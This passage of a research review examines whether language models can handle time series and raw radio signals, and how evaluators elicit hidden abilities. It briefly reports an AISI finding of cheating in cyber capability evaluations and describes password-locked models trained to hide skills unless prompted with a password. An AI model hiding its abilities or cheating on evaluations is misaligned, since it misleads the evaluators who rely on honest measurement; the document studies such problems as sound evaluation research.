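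In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested whether the language model helped in three well-known forecasting systems. They removed it, or replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, and trained the simpler versions. They compared these with the original systems on 13 datasets using two measures of error, for 26 comparisons per system. One of the simpler versions had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

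These counts make the language model look slightly worse than it is, because three simpler versions competed with one original. If all four versions were equally good, a simpler one would still win 19 or 20 times out of 26 by chance. So the language model made no clear difference to OneFitsAll, while Time-LLM seems to have done worse with it. Time-LLM also took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather dataset, while the simpler versions took about two.

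Other tests by Tan and colleagues gave similar results. They tried CALF with pretrained and with random weights, and each kind had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons. Shuffling the input hurt systems with a language model no more than those without one, so the language model apparently didn't make them better at following the order of events. When they cut the training data to 10%, CALF forecast better without its language model in 12 of 14 comparisons.

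Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that these tests were too narrow because each system was trained and tested on the same dataset. They trained GPT-2-based forecasters on 55 datasets together, then tested them on 10 of these and on 7 new ones. In all, the data contained over 8 billion observations. When the language model was frozen, the pretrained version had the lowest error on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 new ones. On those six new datasets, its squared error was 4% to 60% lower than that of the version without a language model.

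This is good evidence that pretraining can help when the data is unfamiliar, but the advantage is far from general. On the other four familiar datasets, the system forecast better without a language model. Replacing GPT-2 with the stronger Qwen-3 did not consistently improve the forecasts. The systems also received a written description of each dataset, and leaving it out made the forecasts worse. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the model's knowledge of text, which would be useful in practice but isn't evidence of skill with numbers.

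Two reviews from August 2026 are similarly cautious. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls the evidence mixed and warns that if researchers also change the encoder or the tuning effort when they remove the language model, they are comparing different systems. *The Illusion of Replacement* finds that many early attempts to feed tables, graphs and time series to language models as text did not establish that the language model caused the gains. The same doubt applies to radio, where a vision transformer with no language model almost matched RF-GPT on 5G settings.

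### How much people prepare the data

Models that handle many kinds of data also depend on processing done before the data reaches the shared network. *AION-1* (2025) converts 39 kinds of astronomical data into discrete tokens, then combines them in one transformer. *Prompting Particle Physics* (2026) uses 88.9 million training events and a separate tokeniser for each of its seven types of data. *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2025) covers about 12 types of data with specialised tokenisers and separate output layers.

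Researchers still have to do this work when they start from an existing general model. *Monkey King Bang* (2026) extends the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to six scientific fields. It compresses DNA, proteins and molecules into a fixed number of tokens, but keeps weather and other Earth data on a grid of latitude and longitude to preserve information about which places are close together. *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method meant to add a new type of data from few examples. The method still needs an existing encoder for that data, a trained layer to convert the encoder's output, and another network that generates adjustments to the model's weights.

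Radio researchers prepared their inputs just as carefully. DeepRx received the pilots and a rough channel estimate, Choukroun and Wolf built the parity checks into their decoder, and conventional processing found the packets for the WiFi receivers. This preparation is a fair objection to any claim that these networks learned radio reception from raw data.

Conventional preparation of the data is a weaker objection to the claim that a network could learn the preparation steps too. In some cases, as with DeepRx's channel estimate, the preparation mainly reduced the amount of training needed. In others, nobody has tested whether a network could learn the steps. A network that found, synchronised and decoded real WiFi packets from an unmarked recording, with no conventional steps, would settle the question for WiFi.

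### Trainable and already able

Whether a model could in principle do the necessary calculation is a poor test of whether it can use a kind of data. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, prove that a language model can simulate any algorithm if its output is repeatedly fed back as input, and show that this is true even of models with random weights. On their account, training makes a model easier to program, so that a person can find a prompt that produces the desired computation. An untrained network can therefore decode WiFi in principle, but this is of no use to someone with a recording to decode.

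A more informative question is what researchers had to add before the model could use the data.

| Experiment | New data | What researchers trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Delétang and colleagues | Images and speech | Nothing |
| Lu and colleagues | Bits, images and proteins | About 0.1% of the weights |
| Qiu and colleagues, frozen version | Numerical series | An encoder and an output layer |
| *AION-1* | Astronomical measurements | A transformer for all 39 types |
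| EMRB | Simulated IQ recordings | Nothing, but the models could run code |

*Seeing Radio* most clearly separates whether data contains information from whether a model can use it, because its experiments used the same model and the same kinds of picture throughout. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from little better than guessing to about 77%. The pictures already contained the information, but the model could not use it until it had a modest amount of training.

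A general model may be able to use a kind of data that it cannot interpret directly. In EMRB, the best models worked as code agents and answered most questions about raw recordings correctly, although the language model itself never had to process the samples.

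## What text prompts alone can and cannot show about a model's abilities

Someone who tests a model only with text prompts would see little sign that it could do anything with a radio recording. The same model may do much better if it can run code or gets some training, and a small network trained for the task may do better still. Text-only testing therefore tends to underestimate what models can do with data. This is an inference from the radio results and from research on how to test language models. Nobody seems to have made the argument about radio in particular, and there are good objections to it.

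### How poorly text carries a signal

One millisecond of a 20 MHz WiFi channel is 20,000 IQ samples, or 40,000 numbers. Written as integers at about three tokens each, these take about 120,000 tokens. At the top rate of 802.11a, a transmitter can send 54,000 bits in that time, or 6,750 bytes. The model would therefore read about 18 tokens for every byte it could recover, whereas one token of ordinary text covers about four bytes. The samples of the "Ode to Joy" packet would take about 5,300 tokens, while the line of verse inside it would take about 20 as text.

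Most of these tokens are needed because the samples are written as text. LEMMO's encoder puts 16 samples into each token, so the same millisecond takes 1,250 tokens. Zou and colleagues described applying a transformer directly to raw IQ samples as computationally infeasible, which is one reason RF-GPT uses spectrograms. LEMMO avoided this problem nine months later.

After reading the numbers, a model still has to decode the signal. Even with the usual fast method, the Fourier transform of one 802.11a symbol takes 192 complex multiplications. A millisecond of signal holds 250 symbols, so it takes 48,000 complex multiplications before equalisation. A language model without tools has to do this arithmetic inside its network or write it out, and a mistake in an early step spreads to many subcarriers.

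### Four different tests

People who say that a model can or can't use radio signals may have any of four tests in mind.

| Test | Radio example | What a good result shows | What a bad result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, prompt only | Qwen2.5-VL on pictures of signals | The model has the ability and the prompt brings it out | Whether another prompt, tools or training would work |
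| Untuned model with code tools | EMRB | The model can choose and program suitable calculations | Whether better software around the model would help |
| Fine-tuned model | RF-GPT | The model can use this data after this much training | Whether more or better examples would help |
| Separate network trained for the task | DeepRx | The data contains the information and training can find it | Whether a different design would succeed |

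The radio example for the prompt-only test uses pictures, which suit this kind of model better than long lists of numbers. A text prompt would probably not have worked any better.

Zou and colleagues ran three of these tests on questions about 5G settings, using the same kind of picture in each, and only the untuned models did badly. They did not give an untuned model the underlying samples and a code interpreter. EMRB suggests that a recent model could have answered some of the questions that way.

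DeepRx is a specialised receiver that has never processed a word, so its success is no evidence that a chat model such as GPT-6 could decode radio signals. If a chat model fails at the task in a chat window, that may show that the model can't do it, but it is no evidence that neural networks in general can't.

Even an untuned model can do things that its replies don't show. Chinchilla predicted image data well enough to compress it better than PNG does, but the images it generated were incoherent. Someone who saw only those images would have had little reason to suspect that the model had found any structure in the data.

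### What a failed prompt proves

In July 2020, while testing OpenAI's GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings nearly always worked eventually (Gwern, 2020).

Gwern's longer essay on GPT-3 gives examples of how much the prompt can affect results. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the model at first scored below chance, and better prompts raised this to more than 70%. Its arithmetic improved enormously when people wrote numbers with commas, because the commas changed how the digits were split into tokens. This matters for radio, where the whole input would be numbers. Adding worked examples to a prompt can also hurt. For translation from French, a prompt with ten examples did worse than one with none,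 apparently because GPT-3 continued the examples as if they were a story.

Taken literally, the principle makes it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try. In practice, people need a narrower claim, for example that nobody could get the model to do a task with a month's work and a given budget. Repeated failure is evidence for this, and the evidence gets stronger as the attempts become more varied and skilful.

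Some failures are also certain in advance. If the input is a spectrogram that leaves out the phase needed to recover the bits, no prompt will enable the model to recover them.

### What evaluators do about it

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out what a model can do. METR (2024), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published example guidelines for elicitation, which aims to estimate what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without doing all of that work. A text prompt alone falls well short of the minimum METR recommends, which is basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, plus the ability to reason step by step, run commands and see their output.

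The evaluators then study the model's failures on a set of practice tasks. Some failures are spurious, meaning an easy fix would work on nearly every task, as with a bug that cuts off the instructions. Real failures have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs fall in between, since a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. On the final test tasks, the evaluators correct every spurious failure or count the run as a success, but they still count real failures against the model.

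Several of the radio failures look spurious by this standard. GPT-5 did not consistently give correct answers that Zou and colleagues' parser could read, and METR lists failure to follow simple formatting as spurious. METR also lists giving up with plenty of budget left, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did on one EMRB problem. Difficulty with mental arithmetic counts as a real failure only when mental arithmetic is unavoidable. On that view, failing to decode samples typed into a chat window shows a real limitation only if the model could not have used code.

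METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories are valid. It also says that evaluators using the method may miss a limitation that was easy to fix or dismiss one that was real.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for a proper baseline, a pilot study, protection against leaks from training to test data, and reports of negative results. Its examples of elicitation, all of which leave the model's weights unchanged, include careful prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another.

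AI developers commonly use two methods to measure a model's abilities, according to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse requests, and build software around it. The other is to fine-tune the model for the particular ability being tested. The first method is convenient because developers can use the same model for many tests. Fine-tuning is more informative for an unfamiliar input such as radio, since *Seeing Radio* found that examples in the prompt brought out far less ability than training did.

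### How much elicitation adds

METR (2024) measured how much different methods improved models' performance on a mixed set of fairly easy agent tasks. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts, tools and how agents choose between possible actions added less. These models are long out of date, and METR warns that the tasks may have suited GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate the gain. METR also thought that people with access to the weights could do significantly better.

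In 2023, Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* introduced a common scale for such gains. The scale, called compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training computation would have produced the same improvement. AISI cites compute-equivalent gains of five to twenty times.

A model's score also depends on how much computation it may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) raised the usual limits. The Decoder reports that the study covered seven benchmarks and that success rates rose by as much as 25%, with newer models gaining more. A limit that was fair to last year's models can therefore understate what this year's models can do. As a result, proper testing now takes a lot of computation, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some evaluations use hundreds of millions of tokens.

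Some researchers want to report a model's ability as a curve instead of a single score. Noam Brown, in the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposed reporting performance against computation. METR (2026) similarly treats ability as a curve of score against money spent, for both people and AI agents. It usually draws the agents' curve as flattening sooner, so extra spending helps a person more, though it says this could change. EMRB's scores, obtained with a limit of 15 turns, are single points on curves that nobody has measured. ReconPilot raised some of those scores through better software alone.

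### The opposite mistake

A prompt can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes how GPT-3 gave serious answers to absurd questions, such as how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When the prompt invited it to answer nonsense with "Yo be real", it seemed able to tell absurd questions from sensible ones. The computer scientist Ernest Davis then tried other questions with a similar prompt that also allowed "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. The prompt had made it more likely to reject questions, which is easy to mistake for good judgement if most of the test questions are absurd.

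Trying many prompts also raises the chance that one will score well by luck. Suppose a model guesses at random on a test of 20 signals, each with eight possible labels. It will get 2.5 right on average. If an experimenter tries 100 prompts and the guesses are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one prompt gets seven or more right, nearly three times the average expected from guessing. METR guards against this by separating practice tasks from test tasks, because a prompt that scored well by luck has no advantage on new signals.

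Models can also score well without having the ability being tested. METR recommends checking whether a model has memorised the solutions, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A chat model can explain the whole WiFi receive chain correctly and still be unable to carry it out. In EMRB, models usually knew the right formula but often put the wrong measurements into it. A written exam on the same subject would have made them look much better. Text-only testing can therefore overestimate a model's skill with data when the tester asks about signals, and underestimate it when the tester supplies a signal as text.

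Decoding tests are unusually hard to pass without the ability to decode. If the packet holds 800 random bits and the tester keeps them secret, a model can't guess them, recall them from training or pass by giving a plausible explanation instead. A test that asks a model to name a modulation from a short list is much easier to pass by guessing.

### Teaching or revealing

The strongest objection to this argument is that fine-tuning may teach a model new abilities. RF-GPT became nearly perfect at naming radio technologies only after training on 625,000 question-answer pairs. If that training taught it the skill, then its results with the original prompt did not understate what it could do at the time.

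Zou and colleagues also trained versions on part of the data. The table gives their scores in per cent.

| Share of training data | Technology | Number of WiFi users | 5G settings | Overlap between signals | Modulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.3 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 57.4 |
| 50% | 99.7 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 62.9 |
| 100% | 99.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 83.6 | 68.1 |

On four of the five tests, the model was still improving after hundreds of thousands of examples, which suggests that the examples were teaching it. Technology recognition had levelled off by the first row, but that row already represents about 156,000 pairs, so the results don't show whether the model needed a few dozen pairs or a hundred thousand.

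The version trained on the same scenes with a single instruction did far worse, so fine-tuning partly gives the model practice with a type of question, on top of any knowledge of signals. This also makes the scores harder to interpret.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can give exactly the same score before training. What differs is how much the model has to absorb from the examples. They measure this by treating the model as a compressor, as Delétang and colleagues did, so that the loss on a label is the number of bits needed to store it. The excess description length is

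EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose a model has to choose among eight modulations. It starts by guessing, which gives a loss of 3 bits per label, and after 1,000 examples its loss is 0.1 bits per label. If the loss drops to 0.1 after the first four examples, the EDL is 4 × 2.9, or about 12 bits. If the loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000, the EDL is about 1,450 bits. The loss starts and ends at the same values in both cases, but in the first the model needed only a few examples to identify which of its existing skills to use, while in the second it had to learn the task.

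*Bits That Count*, presented at a 2026 conference, tested the idea on real language models, using tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited the number of weights that training could change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed as much as half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

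Neither measure is conclusive alone. Even a model that knows nothing about an easy task can learn it from little information, so a low figure needs a baseline. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models quickly learn the required answer format, which can look like unlocking a hidden ability. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

### An experiment that would separate them

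A test on radio could use a task small enough to write out as text. The experimenter would simulate signals, each with one of eight modulations, and write 64 equalised points from each signal as 128 numbers, or about 400 tokens. An open-weight model would name the modulation from these numbers. The experimenter would first train the model on an unrelated naming task to teach it the answer format, then fine-tune it on between one and 100,000 radio examples, recording the loss on each name before training on that example.

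The result would need three comparisons:

- A copy of the model that certainly has the ability. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain skills unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to bring the skills back without it. The experimenter could teach a copy to name modulations, lock the skill in the same way, and see how few examples unlock it.
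- A network of the same design with random weights, which has nothing to reveal.
- A copy of the original model trained with the names consistently swapped, so that QPSK is always labelled 16-QAM, for example.

If the original model learned almost as quickly as the locked copy, the training would mostly be revealing an ability the model already had. If it learned no faster than the random network, the model would be acquiring the ability during training. A result in between would be harder to interpret, because the original model can already read numbers and the random network can't, which gives the original an advantage unrelated to radio.

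One copy of the model learns the true names for the patterns, and the other learns swapped names. Both copies read numbers equally well and have the same patterns to find, so they differ only in whether the names are true. If the true names took far fewer examples to learn, the model must already have connected them with the patterns in some form. If both sets took equally many examples, it probably hadn't, though it might still have had some sense of the patterns without connecting them with the names.

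Testing the model on signals from a second simulator, kept out of training, would show whether it had learned about modulations or about quirks of the first simulator. The experimenter should also give the untuned model the same points and a code interpreter. It might name most of the modulations without any fine-tuning, since a few lines of code can count clusters of points.
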